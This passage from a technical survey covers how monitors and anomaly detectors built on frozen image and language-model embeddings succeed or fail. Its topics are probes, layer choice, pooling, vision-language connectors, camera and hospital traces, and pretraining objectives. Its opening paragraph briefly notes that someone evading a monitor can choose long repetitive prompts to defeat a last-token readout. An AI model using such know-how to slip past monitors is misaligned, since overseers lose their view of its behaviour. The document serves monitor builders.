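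These results are compatible with the injectivity theorem, which assumes exact arithmetic. Many models run in a 16-bit format in which the numbers just above 1 are 1/128 apart, so rounding can erase a tiny difference. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions even in models with weights rounded to 4 bits, but they sampled ordinary text and code, where long runs of one token are rare. Barbero and colleagues did not test monitors, but someone trying to evade one can choose the prompt, and a readout that uses only the last token would be a poor choice against long repetitive text.

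### Choosing a layer

A monitor that reads only an encoder's last layer may miss a cue that was easy to read a few layers earlier. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained an image encoder with 1.9 billion parameters to match images and videos to captions, then tested its frozen layers one by one as input for other tasks. One task was to track objects through a video by matching patches between neighbouring frames, using only feature similarity. The table gives the tracking scores, where higher is better.

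| Encoder | Pretraining | Best layer | Score at best layer | Score at last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | Matching captions | 32 of 50 | 56.8 | 42.8 |
| AIMv2-3B | Writing captions | 13 of 24 | 54.7 | 29.3 |
| SigLIP2-so | Captions and spatial tasks | 15 of 27 | 51.4 | 45.3 |
| CLIP-L | Matching captions | 17 of 24 | 39.4 | 37.1 |
| DINOv2-g | Images only | 40 of 40 | 58.5 | 58.5 |

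Bolya and colleagues traced the drop in their own encoder to a change at layer 33. Up to layer 32, each patch mostly exchanges information with its neighbours. From layer 33 on, a few background patches collect information about the whole image, and all the other patches draw on them. This helps the encoder produce one summary to compare with a caption, but it blurs what each patch records about its own location.

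The best layer depends on the cue. Depth estimation worked best at layer 39 of the same encoder. DINOv2, which had no drop in tracking, was best at reading printed text in its middle layers and much worse by the final layer. The drop was generally smaller for tasks closer to the pretraining objective. In speech encoders, what a probe can read also varies by layer.

No layer can contain more information about the image than the layers it is computed from, by the data processing inequality. The rise and fall along the network is therefore a change in usable information. Further training can recover much of what the last layer lost. Bolya and colleagues tuned the encoder so that its last layer reproduced its own layer 41 and matched the outlines drawn by a separate segmentation model, which raised the last layer's tracking score from 42.8 to 61.5. A monitor builder can use less compute by reading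 layer 32 and skipping the later layers.

### Pooling many vectors into one

Image encoders usually produce one vector for each patch of the image, and builders often average these into a single embedding. For an encoder with 576 patches and 1,024 numbers per patch, averaging reduces 589,824 numbers to 1,024. If a mattress on the road changes four patch vectors by the same amount, it changes the average by 1/144 of that amount. Cunningham and colleagues' averaging probe did poorly on long prompts for the same reason.

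Averaging also discards the order of the vectors. This matters less for patches, since an encoder can store a patch's position in its vector. For video, the order can be lost completely. Bolya and colleagues embed a video by encoding eight frames separately and averaging the results, which they found very effective for matching videos to captions. But the same eight frames in reverse order have the same average, so a monitor that reads only this embedding cannot distinguish an approaching car from one backing away. The eight separate embeddings, kept in order, still contain that information.

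### From image features to a language model

A builder can also use a vision-language model as the monitor and ask it in words whether the road is foggy. In many such models, a small network called a connector converts the image encoder's output into vectors that the language model can process. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, measured what the connectors of three models do to image features. LLaVA's connector keeps all 576 patch vectors. Qwen2.5-VL's merges every four neighbouring patches into one, leaving 144 vectors, and Idefics2's reduces 576 to 64.

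For LLaVA and Idefics2, only about half of the images most similar to a given image before the connector were still among the most similar after it. For Qwen2.5-VL, about a tenth were. In searches that used the features to find other birds of the same species in a collection of photographs, the share with a correct result among the first five fell from 21.8% before the connector to 17.2% after it for LLaVA, and from 30.8% to 25.3% for Idefics2. It rose from 11.7% to 26.4% for Qwen2.5-VL, where the lists of similar images had changed most.

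A changed list of neighbours is therefore weak evidence that information is missing. Multiplying the same coordinate of every embedding by 100 would also reorder the neighbours, but dividing by 100 would undo the change. The scaling would greatly affect an OOD detector that measures distances, but would hardly affect a linear probe, which can adjust its weights.

Li, Tang and colleagues also trained networks to rebuild the original patch vectors from the connector's output. Images with a larger rebuilding error tended to get worse captions from LLaVA and Idefics2, but the correlations were weak (between −0.08 and −0.23), and there was no correlation for Qwen2.5-VL. The researchers acknowledge that a large error could mean either that the connector discarded information or that the rebuilding network failed to learn, and a failed probe is ambiguous in the same way.

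Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, found that the main loss occurs after the image encoder. They compared image encoders with vision-language models built on the same frozen encoders. In one of the six tasks, the model sees two pictures of the same scene under different lighting or from different viewpoints, and must decide which of four points in the second picture matches a marked point in the first. Picking the point with the most similar DINOv2 features was right 81.9% of the time. The vision-language model built on DINOv2 was right 17.0% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. Across the tasks, the vision-language models gave a similar mix of answers when the researchers replaced the images with blank ones.

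Fu and colleagues then applied the same similarity test to the features after the connector and inside the language model. The test generally kept working, although its performance fell sharply in the last layer for some tasks. On most tasks, training the language model improved the answers more than training the connector or the encoder did. The cue had reached the language model in readable form, but the language model did not use it.

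The two studies are more compatible than their titles suggest. LLaVA's connector, which keeps every patch, had by far the smallest reconstruction error of the three, and a cue can stay readable even when an image's neighbours change. Other work also attributes most of the loss to the language model. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the model had encoded the visual evidence but failed to use it in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's, or at least 77.5% and 61.0% after allowing for imperfect probes. For InstructBLIP, *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports 98.0% accuracy for a probe on the image encoder, 98.6% for one after the connector and 70.0% for the model's written answers.

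The evidence on spatial relations is mixed. *Response Wide Shut?* finds that image encoders capture little about how objects are arranged. *Sophon* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, reports that linear probes on five frozen encoders identified directions with 83–85% accuracy, while full models that used such encoders reached only 35–55%. In either case, good probe results for an encoder don't justify trusting the answers of a vision-language model built on it, and the encoder may still be usable when that model answers badly.

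### Reading a probe result

A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. A linear probe on 768 numbers has 769 adjustable values, and it can generally fit any labels, even random ones, on up to 769 training examples. The builder therefore has to test it on new frames. Even a probe that passes may be detecting something other than the cue, such as the roads where the fog was filmed.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for probes on language. They train the same kind of probe on a control task with random labels, for example by giving each distinct word a random part of speech and keeping it wherever the word occurs. The probe can learn such labels only by memorising words. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

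selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe scores 90% on the real task and 85% on a control task that gives each word a random label, most of its success could come from memorising. In the part-of-speech experiments in "Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks", linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks and more selective, meaning that their accuracy fell further on the control task.

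Selectivity, the gap between a probe's scores on real and random labels, can mislead too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. An embedding that clearly identifies each word also makes random labels for words easier to learn.

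A control is more informative if it targets a specific nuisance variable. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a language model's reasoning will succeed. Transplants from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, so that position predicts the label as well as before but nothing else about the state does. The real probes beat this control by 0.26 to 0.28 in AUROC on average. Someone building a fog monitor could similarly shuffle the labels among frames from the same road at the same time of day.

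With vision-language models, the text of the question may also give away the answer. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) warns that probes can therefore overstate how much a model relies on an image unless researchers repeat the test without the image.

A positive result that survives such controls shows that this kind of readout can find the cue in data like the test data. It does not show that the probe will work in a new city, or that a larger system built on the encoder uses the cue. Success with a very flexible probe also provides little evidence that a small monitor could find the cue. If only a large neural network can detect the fog from the layer being probed, the builder has to deploy such a network or find a layer where the fog is easier to detect.

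A null probe result supports a much weaker conclusion than a positive one. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested probes on the averaged features of 14 frozen encoders and retrained each probe 1,000 times on shuffled answers to measure what scores chance would produce. Where the real score was no better than chance, the paper concludes only that probes on averaged features recovered little, "not necessarily absent information". A monitor's builder can look further by probing the separate patch vectors and earlier layers, and by using more flexible readouts and more labelled examples. If all of these fail but another encoder succeeds on the same frames, the first encoder probably erased the information, though proving it would require inputs that differ in that information but have identical embeddings.

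## Irrelevant information that moves the monitor's score

A monitor can fail even when a linear probe could easily read the cue from its encoder's embedding. The embedding also records many other properties of the input, such as the time of day or the camera's make, and these move the monitor's score too. If they move it more than the cue does, the monitor misses hazards and raises alarms over harmless frames.

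### A distance score and a probe on the same embedding

An invented embedding shows how large this effect can be. It has 100 independent dimensions, and for clear frames each one follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Fog raises the mean of the first dimension by 3 and leaves the other 99 unchanged. A builder without fog labels might score each frame by its squared distance from the mean clear frame:

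s(z) = z₁² + z₂² + … + z₁₀₀²

For a clear frame, each term has mean 1 and variance 2, so the score has mean 100 and variance 200. For a foggy frame, the first term has mean 1 + 3² = 10 and variance 2 + 4 · 3² = 38, so the score has mean 109 and variance 236.

The score of a random foggy frame minus that of a random clear one has mean 9 and variance 200 + 236 = 436, so its standard deviation is about 20.9. This difference is a sum of many independent terms, so its distribution is roughly a bell curve. The AUROC, the chance that the difference is positive, is therefore about Φ(9/20.9) = Φ(0.43) ≈ 0.67, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

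A probe that reads only the first dimension does far better. The difference between its scores for a foggy and a clear frame has mean 3 and variance 2, so the AUROC is Φ(3/√2) = Φ(2.12) ≈ 0.98. With each threshold set to accept 95% of clear frames, the distance score accepts more than 80% of the foggy frames and the probe accepts about 9%.

The probe's builder needs to know which dimension fog changes, information the distance score doesn't use. This information usually comes from labelled frames, and a few can be enough. If the builder knows the mean clear embedding accurately and uses the difference between it and the mean of ten foggy embeddings as the probe's weights, the AUROC is about 0.93. However, a probe along the first dimension is no better than guessing at detecting a mattress that shifts only the second, while the distance score still reaches an AUROC of 0.67.

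A nuisance can also be entangled with the cue, meaning that both move the embedding in the same direction. Suppose low sun also raises the first dimension by 3. A probe that reads only this dimension then cannot distinguish a clear frame with low sun from a foggy one. If low sun raises the second dimension by 3 as well, the probe can use z₁ − z₂, which cancels the sun's effect. Subtracting z₂ lowers the AUROC from 0.98 to about 0.93, because the second dimension adds its own random variation. The builder can fit these weights only if the training frames include low sun without fog.

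### When richer features make detection worse

Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023), in *No Free Lunch*, prove a general version of the distance calculation. At a fixed false-alarm rate, as dimensions irrelevant to the anomaly are added, the share of anomalies that the monitor detects falls towards the false-alarm rate, which is what guessing would achieve. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, so quadrupling d roughly halves the monitor's advantage over guessing. In the fog example, the distance score's AUROC would be about 0.97 with the fog dimension alone and 0.56 with 768 dimensions.

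They found the same pattern in medical records that list eight measurements per patient. Their detector learned only from healthy patients and flagged people with diabetes by their distance from the nearest healthy patients. It improved as they added the four most relevant measurements and got worse with each of the remaining four.

Reiss and colleagues scored images from the same features in two ways, by the distance to the nearest normal embeddings and with a linear probe trained with labelled anomalies. In each test, the normal images shared one value of a property, such as a single hair colour, and images with any other value counted as anomalies. The table gives the AUROC for DINO features.

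| Property that defines the anomaly | Distance score | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Car model | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Camera elevation around the car | 0.774 | 0.837 |
| Person's identity | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Facial expression | 0.600 | 0.892 |
| Hair colour | 0.585 | 0.871 |
| Beard style | 0.606 | 0.942 |

These results help interpret Yang and colleagues' experiment, in which distance scores barely detected unfamiliar facial expressions. DINO's distance score was almost as poor, but the probe showed that DINO's features contained a good deal of information about expressions.

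*Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023) concludes from the theorem that no single foundation model's representation can suit every anomaly detection task. This conclusion is too strong if the builder has labels, because a probe can give irrelevant dimensions little weight. It may also be too strong without labels, because the theorem assumes that normal embeddings vary equally in every direction. In that case, squared distance is already the best measure of how unusual an embedding is.

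Real embeddings vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose the first dimension has a standard deviation of only 0.5 in both clear and foggy frames. The plain squared distance still reaches an AUROC of only about 0.67. A density score measures each deviation relative to the normal spread, so fog counts as a shift of 6 standard deviations and the AUROC rises to about 0.94. This may partly explain why Keser and colleagues' normalizing flow did so much better than their similarity score on the same road features.

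### Camera and compression traces

Some of the nuisances in an embedding are invisible to people. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) tested 47 frozen image encoders for traces of how a photograph was taken and processed. Of these, 24 were trained to match images to captions, 11 to predict labels, and 12 to produce similar embeddings for altered versions of the same image.

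They processed photographs with six settings of JPEG compression, three of sharpening, three of resizing and four of interpolation (the method of computing new pixels when resizing). For each kind of processing, they trained a linear probe to predict the setting from an encoder's embedding of the photograph. On ImageNet photographs, caption-trained encoders could exceed 80% accuracy for compression, sharpening and resizing, while guessing would give 17% for compression and 33% for the other two. Some label-trained encoders also did well, and self-supervised encoders generally did worst. Interpolation was the hardest to predict.

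To look for traces of the camera, Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with records of the camera and its settings. People may use certain cameras for certain subjects, so the researchers masked the central 95% of each image and put each photographer's pictures in either the training or the test set. Probes on every caption-trained encoder identified the manufacturer from the remaining border with more than 20% accuracy, and some exceeded 30%, compared with 11% for guessing among the nine manufacturers. The kinds of pretraining differed less here than for image processing, and self-supervised encoders best predicted some camera properties.

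Unlike a probe, a distance score cannot ignore such traces. For each unmasked photograph, Ramos and colleagues counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or conventional). The share was 70.0% for a large CLIP model (ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels) and 54.1% for a DINOv2 model. With equal numbers of both types, chance would give about 50%.

They also tested whether the traces change predictions about an image's content. A classifier labelled each test image from its nearest neighbours among the training images. When all the training images had different compression from the test image, accuracy usually fell only slightly. The effect was much larger for some encoders when compression was tied to content. Accuracy rose when only training images of the correct class shared the test image's compression, and fell when only images of other classes shared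 it. Compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, and caption-trained encoders were the most sensitive.

The camera had a similar effect on searches. The researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used one picture of each pair to search for the other. All the encoders did worse when the other photographs in the collection came from the same type of camera as the query, and an encoder that was otherwise nearly perfect could fall below 85%.

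A builder can easily create the harmful combination by accident. If the clear training frames come from the car's own camera and the foggy ones from compressed internet videos, a probe can score well by detecting compression. It may then miss fog when it runs on the car, where every frame has the same compression.

Ramos and colleagues suspect that caption-trained encoders keep more traces because their training uses weak augmentation. They trained a small CLIP-style model with and without random colour changes, greyscale conversion and blurring. These augmentations greatly reduced how well probes could predict the processing settings and how much processing affected classification. Their effect on camera traces was smaller and less consistent. Weak augmentation is probably one cause but not the only one, because the caption-trained encoder SigLIP keeps less information about compression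 even though its training does not use heavy augmentation.

### When the trace is the cue

A monitor for AI-generated images needs the kind of faint trace that a road monitor should ignore. Ramos and colleagues suggested that CLIP's features reveal generated images for the same reason that they reveal which camera took a photo. Later experiments confirm that frozen encoders keep faint traces of image generators, but these traces differ from the fine detail that compression alters.

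In *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026) trained linear probes to separate real photographs from images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used a training set corrected for known biases and tested the probes on ten generators, nine of which were not in the training set. The average AUROC was 0.849 for an OpenCLIP encoder and 0.988 for the largest version of DINOv3.

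To find out what the probes detected, Cozzolino and colleagues used a diffusion model to turn real photographs partway into noise and then back into images. The results looked almost identical to the originals, yet the probe's score rose sharply with the amount of noise. When they combined the coarse structure of one image with the fine detail of its counterpart, the score depended mostly on the coarse structure. Consistent with this, the DINOv3 probe stayed fairly accurate even under strong JPEG compression, which mainly affects fine detail. The evidence that the probes rely on coarse structure comes from images made with only two versions of Stable Diffusion, although the probes also worked on newer generators.

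Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity Prevails*, attribute recent encoders' ability to detect generated images to the presence of such images in their web pretraining data. They compared two DINOv3 encoders with the same architecture, one trained on web images and the other on satellite images. On a difficult collection of realistic images, a probe on the web-trained encoder detected 89.5% of the generated ones, compared with 12.1% for a probe on the satellite-trained encoder. The satellite-trained encoder's probe still correctly classified 94.8% of the real photographs.

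The comparison does not isolate the effect of generated images, because the satellite collection also lacked ordinary photographs. In addition, Cozzolino and colleagues' probe on the largest DINOv3 model detected images from a generator released after that model. A probe can therefore detect a generator's images even if the encoder never saw them during pretraining, though seeing similar images may still help.

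When a monitor detects generated images, whether a signal is irrelevant depends on what the monitor is for. Many diffusion models include an autoencoder, and a real photograph passed through it keeps its content but picks up faint traces. Two studies found that DINOv3 probes barely respond to these traces, but they judged the result differently. Cozzolino and colleagues treat such images as real, so they consider it a strength that their probe accepts 95.5% of them, compared with 97.9% of untouched photographs. Zhou and colleagues consider it a serious weakness that their probe flags no more than 8%, because they treat the images as fake. A specialised detector trained on rebuilt images flagged between 68% and 99.7%.

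Researchers also disagree about which encoders work best. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports that results now favour DINOv2 and DINOv3, but *TAP into the Patch Tokens* (2026) found that caption-trained encoders such as SigLIP2 and Perception Encoder did better than both on another benchmark. In *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), a method that needs no training on generated images worked much worse with DINOv2 and DINOv3 than with CLIP. The paper suggests that DINO's training makes it insensitive to small local changes. Model size may also have contributed, since the paper used a small DINOv3 model and Cozzolino and colleagues found that larger ones generally did better. These studies used different scores and test images, so they do not support a general ranking of pretraining objectives.

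### Hospital signatures in tissue images

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin slices of stained tissue, which many laboratories now scan. Differences in dyes, procedures and scanners give each hospital's images a recognisable signature. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured this signature in ten encoders trained on tissue images. They used 2,000 small image patches, covering five types of cancer and five medical centres, and found the 50 nearest neighbours of each patch. Their robustness index is

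R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

where both counts are totals over all the patches. An index above 1 means that cancer type influences the neighbourhoods more than the medical centre does. Only one encoder, Virchow2, exceeded 1, with an index of 1.2. For the encoder Phikon-v2, the index was 0.74, and a linear classifier identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83%.

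De Jong and colleagues then linked the signatures to mistakes. When a nearest-neighbour classifier chose the wrong cancer type, they checked which centres the misleading neighbours came from. Without any signature, one in five would come from the same centre as the patch being classified. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre.

*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test of 20 encoders across 34 medical centres, which found robustness problems in every encoder. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part in the study, describes a model that confidently labelled a patch of clearly malignant tissue as normal. The patch came from a hospital that the model had associated with healthy tissue. Similarly, a probe meant to detect fog can detect compression instead,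 and a probe on a language model can learn to recognise the type of prompt instead of the behaviour it should flag.

### Correcting for nuisances

The simplest remedy is matched calibration data, meaning normal inputs recorded under the same conditions as those the monitor will see. Suppose a new camera raises the second dimension of the invented embedding by 3. Clear frames from the new camera then get the same distance scores as foggy frames from the old one. The builder can correct for this without any examples of fog by collecting clear frames from the new camera and measuring distances from their mean. This removes the camera's constant offset but not the ordinary variation in the other dimensions, so the AUROC returns only to 0.67.

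Evidence from tissue images suggests that such corrections help but don't fully solve the problem. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) compared embeddings of matched tissue images from seven scanners. For one encoder, the embeddings from each scanner formed a cloud of similar shape but in a different place, as they would if each scanner added a nearly constant offset. Yet the researchers could reliably match scans of the same tissue across scanners only by using features from the original encoder's last few layers. After they fine-tuned the encoder to ignore scanner differences, they could match scans equally well using features from about eight layers earlier, and better still using features from the end of the network. They infer that correcting the final features can't remove the whole effect. Kömen and colleagues likewise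 found that corrections applied after pretraining considerably reduced hospital-related errors but didn't eliminate them.

Labeling normal images can improve anomaly detection even when no anomalies are available. Reiss and colleagues fine-tuned an encoder to classify the known values of one property among normal images, then scored new images by distance. Fine-tuning on facial expression labels raised the AUROC for detecting an unfamiliar expression from 0.547 to 0.708, while fine-tuning on identity labels raised it only to 0.553. Labels for the wrong property can also lower the AUROC, as when fine-tuning on head angle reduced it from 0.975 to 0.728 for detecting an unfamiliar person.

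It is often easier to list what a monitor should ignore than what it should detect. *Red PANDA* (Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen, 2022) uses this knowledge to train an encoder on normal images labelled for a nuisance, such as the camera's viewing direction. The training spreads the embeddings evenly within each nuisance group, so that all the groups have similar distributions and the embedding no longer reveals the group. A second network learns to rebuild each image from its embedding and nuisance label, which encourages the encoder to keep all other information about the image.

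Cohen and colleagues tested this on images of toys, with some combinations of familiar toys and viewing directions missing from the training data. A good monitor should treat these new combinations as normal. With the original pretrained features, a distance score separated them from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.819, where 0.5 would be ideal. Their method reduced this to 0.581, while the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar toys rose from 0.908 to 0.953. The method worked less well on images of shoes, where the irrelevant attribute was whether the image was a photograph or a sketch. The AUROC for new combinations rose from 0.631 to 0.711, although the AUROC for detecting true anomalies also rose, from 0.500 to 0.781.

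The method also assumes that the relevant properties have similar distributions in every nuisance group. If trucks are much more common at night, making the day and night embeddings match could force some truck embeddings to resemble those of cars. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that such methods work less well on uncurated images than on the synthetic or carefully selected ones in their tests.

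Filiot and colleagues instead fine-tuned ten pathology encoders to ignore differences between scanners and stains, without using diagnostic labels. The encoders' average score on a version of the robustness index that runs from 0 to 1 rose from 0.72 to 0.87. In one set of lymph-node images, Phikon-v2's embeddings had clustered by medical centre, regardless of whether the tissue contained cancer. After fine-tuning, they clustered by cancer status and were almost unrelated to the centre, even though the fine-tuning data included none of these centres. Overall performance on three collections of medical tasks improved for all ten encoders, though a few results on individual collections got worse. The researchers work for the company that developed the method, and they did not directly test diagnoses at new hospitals. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026)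 offers indirect support, since its own measure of how embeddings are arranged closely tracked how much classifiers relied on such shortcuts.

Fine-tuning has given mixed results for detecting generated images. Zhou and colleagues adapted DINOv3 with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights, on images from one generator. Accuracy on their difficult collection fell from 91.4% to 80.3% or 71.8%, depending on the number of added weights. Cozzolino and colleagues also used LoRA on DINOv3, and their average AUROC over ten generators rose from 0.988 to 0.995. A builder who adapts an encoder therefore has to retest it on images from new sources. Any other monitor that shares the encoder also needs retesting. For example, a pathology encoder that ignores scanner differences after fine-tuning may no longer support a monitor for faulty scanners.

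## Objectives that match altered views or rebuild the input

Filiot and colleagues had to fine-tune finished encoders to make their embeddings insensitive to scanners. A joint-embedding objective produces this kind of insensitivity during pretraining, and developers decide what it covers when they choose the augmentations. If they randomly recolour every training image, a monitor built on the encoder is at a disadvantage in detecting discoloured pills on a production line. A reconstruction objective puts other cues at risk because it favours features that account for much of the pixel variation. An encoder trained this way can fail to represent a hairline crack that a joint-embedding encoder would keep.

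### How matching two views removes a property

Suppose that developers make two random alterations of image i, and that the encoder gives them the embeddings zᵢ and zᵢ′. SimCLR, the joint-embedding method that Yang and colleagues tested on faces and cars, uses this loss:

lossᵢ = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zᵢ′)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ′)/τ) ]

Here sim is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, and the sum runs over all images j in the batch, including i. The constant τ, called the temperature, sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity.

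In a batch of two images with τ = 0.1, an encoder that ignores colour might give the two versions of a pill a similarity of 0.9, and a similarity of 0.5 to the other image. The fraction is then 0.98 and the loss 0.02. An encoder that also records colour might give the two differently coloured versions a similarity of only 0.6, which raises the loss to 0.31. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which pushes the encoder to ignore colour and every other property that the augmentations alter. An encoder that gave every image the same embedding would have an even higher loss of 0.69.

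### What the theory says an encoder keeps

Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, work out which properties remain in the embedding. They study an idealised loss that the contrastive loss approaches as the number of comparison images grows:

L(f) = average of ‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖² − H(f(x))

The first term penalises any difference between the embeddings of an image x and its altered version x̃. The second rewards high entropy, meaning embeddings that spread evenly over the available space.

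In their model, a smooth, reversible process generates each image from a list of underlying properties. Content is the part of the list that augmentation never changes, and style is the rest. The theorem requires that every style property has some chance of changing, that all combinations of properties can occur, and that the embedding has exactly as many numbers as there are content properties. Any smooth encoder that minimises the loss then outputs a reversible function of the content, so the embedding contains all the information about content and only the information about style that the content implies.

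In the proof, the mismatch term is zero for an encoder that depends only on content, and any dependence on style would make it positive. Among encoders that depend only on content, those that use all of it do best on the entropy term, because discarding some would leave the embeddings less spread out.

The augmentations determine what counts as "content" in this sense, regardless of how important it is. For example, the colour of a traffic light is style if the augmentations include recolouring, and a smear on the camera lens is content if no augmentation resembles it.

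Von Kügelgen and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial data with five content and five style variables. A regression on the learned embeddings explained 98% to 100% of the variation in content. It explained only 7% of the variation in style when all the variables were independent, but 80% when style depended on content. A fog monitor could use this kind of dependence, as when trucks were more common in fog, but only while the pattern held.

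They then trained encoders on rendered images of seven kinds of object, with known positions and colours. The table shows how often a linear classifier identified the object from the embedding, and how much of the variation in the other properties a regression explained.

| Augmentation | Kind of object | Object position | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
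| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

Colour distortion removed the background hue almost completely, as the theory predicts. The result for small crops alone is more worrying for someone choosing an encoder. Cropping does not change the kind of object, so the kind should count as content, yet the classifier did no better than guessing among seven kinds. The background hue was probably enough to match two crops of one image, so training stopped rewarding anything harder. The encoder learned to represent the objects only when colour distortion made that shortcut useless. Crops also shift the object within the frame, but much of its position unexpectedly survived when both augmentations were used.

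A list of the augmentations used in pretraining is therefore useful only as a first guess about what an encoder has lost. The encoder may still keep part of a cue that the augmentations alter, and it may never have learned some of the cues they leave unchanged.

### Two scores for three features

Joint embedding and reconstruction are harder to compare in deep networks than in linear encoders, for which *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) solves both objectives exactly. In its reconstruction objective, the model encodes an altered image and decodes the result, and the loss is the squared difference between the output and the original image.

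The solutions simplify when an image's features are independent of each other. Let g be the variance of a feature across images, and s the variance of the noise that augmentation adds to it. The encoder can represent only a few features, and the objective determines which ones.

In joint embedding, a constraint that keeps the embeddings varied fixes the variance of each output at 1. If the encoder multiplies a feature by a weight w, this means w²(g + s) = 1. Two altered versions of an image differ only in their noise, so their outputs differ by an average squared amount of

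2w²s = 2s/(g + s) = 2 [1 − g/(g + s)]

The features that cost least are those with the largest g/(g + s).

In reconstruction, leaving out a feature adds its full variance g to the error, because the decoder's best estimate is then the feature's average. If the encoder keeps the feature, the best linear estimate from the noisy version reduces the error by g²/(g + s). This reduction is the square of the score g/√(g + s), so reconstruction keeps the features with the largest scores.

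Now suppose a camera inspects objects on a production line, and the encoder has room for two of three features.

| Feature | g | s | Joint embedding: g/(g + s) | Reconstruction: g/√(g + s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object shape | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.79 |
| Colour cast | 9 | 36 | 0.20 | 1.34 |
| Hairline crack | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.20 |

Joint embedding and reconstruction both keep the shape, but joint embedding also keeps the crack and drops the colour cast, while reconstruction does the opposite.

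If a feature and its noise both become ten times larger, the reconstruction score rises tenfold but the joint-embedding score stays the same. The crack scores poorly under reconstruction simply because it is faint. Without augmentation, the reconstruction score is √g, and the encoder keeps the features with the most variance, as the classical compression method principal component analysis does. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) points out that this method is closely related to linear autoencoders. Joint embedding without augmentation gives every feature a score of 1, so it doesn't favor any of them.

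Joint embedding does not protect a cue just because it is faint, though. If the developers add a blur that raises the crack's noise to 0.2, its score falls to 0.17, and the encoder drops the crack and keeps the colour cast. Joint embedding also does not reliably remove faint nuisances. If the images have a fourth feature, a fixed noise pattern from the camera's sensor with a variance of 0.01, and no augmentation alters it, the pattern scores 1.00 and replaces the object's shape in the encoder. Its reconstruction score is only 0.10, the lowest of the four. This fits with what Ramos and colleagues suspect, that weak augmentation leaves camera traces in an encoder.

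Van Assel and colleagues divide the data into useful features and nuisances, and express this trade-off as how strongly augmentation must disturb the nuisances before the encoder drops them. If the colour cast is the nuisance in the original example, joint embedding needs a noise variance above 2.25 to drop it, while reconstruction needs one above about 2,070. When the nuisances are faint, reconstruction has the advantage and may need no augmentation.

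If the augmentation is too weak, both self-supervised objectives leave nuisances in the embedding, even with unlimited data. Collecting ten times as many unlabelled photographs, for example, would not remove the colour cast from the embedding. With labels, a linear model eventually learns to disregard nuisances, whatever the augmentation, because it sees many versions of them under the same label.

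### From the linear model to deep networks

The calculation is not a forecast for any real encoder, because it assumes that features are independent, that augmentation adds noise to each of them separately, and that there is room for only two features. An image encoder has hundreds of numbers for each patch and can combine pixels in nonlinear ways, so it may keep the shape, the colour cast and the crack. Esser and colleagues list how deep networks behave under these objectives as an open question. The order of priority plausibly carries over to real encoders, in which case the low-scoring features would be the first to become weak or hard to read.

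Van Assel and colleagues used corrupted photographs to compare DINO and BYOL, which match altered views, with the masked autoencoder MAE, which rebuilds the pixels of hidden patches. For each encoder, they measured how well a linear classifier recognised objects at three levels of corruption. With pixelated images, MAE's accuracy fell from 64.9% at the mildest level to 46.8% at the most severe, while DINO's fell from 68.7% to 60.2%. Across pixelation, random noise and zoom blur, the average relative drop was 25.1% for MAE, 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL.

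This agrees with the theory's prediction for strong nuisances, though BYOL used a different architecture from the other two. A camera-fault monitor needs to tell sharp images from blurred ones, which is the opposite of recognising objects equally well in both. The experiment does not show whether DINO's embeddings still record the blur.

In one demonstration, embeddings from the joint-embedding method VICReg separated the classes much less clearly on small photographs covered in heavy artificial fog than on clean ones. Adding light fog to the augmentations improved the separation. This change suits object recognition in a car but would probably harm a fog monitor built on the same encoder, because training now penalises any embedding that records the fog.

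### Does masked image modelling suit OOD detection?

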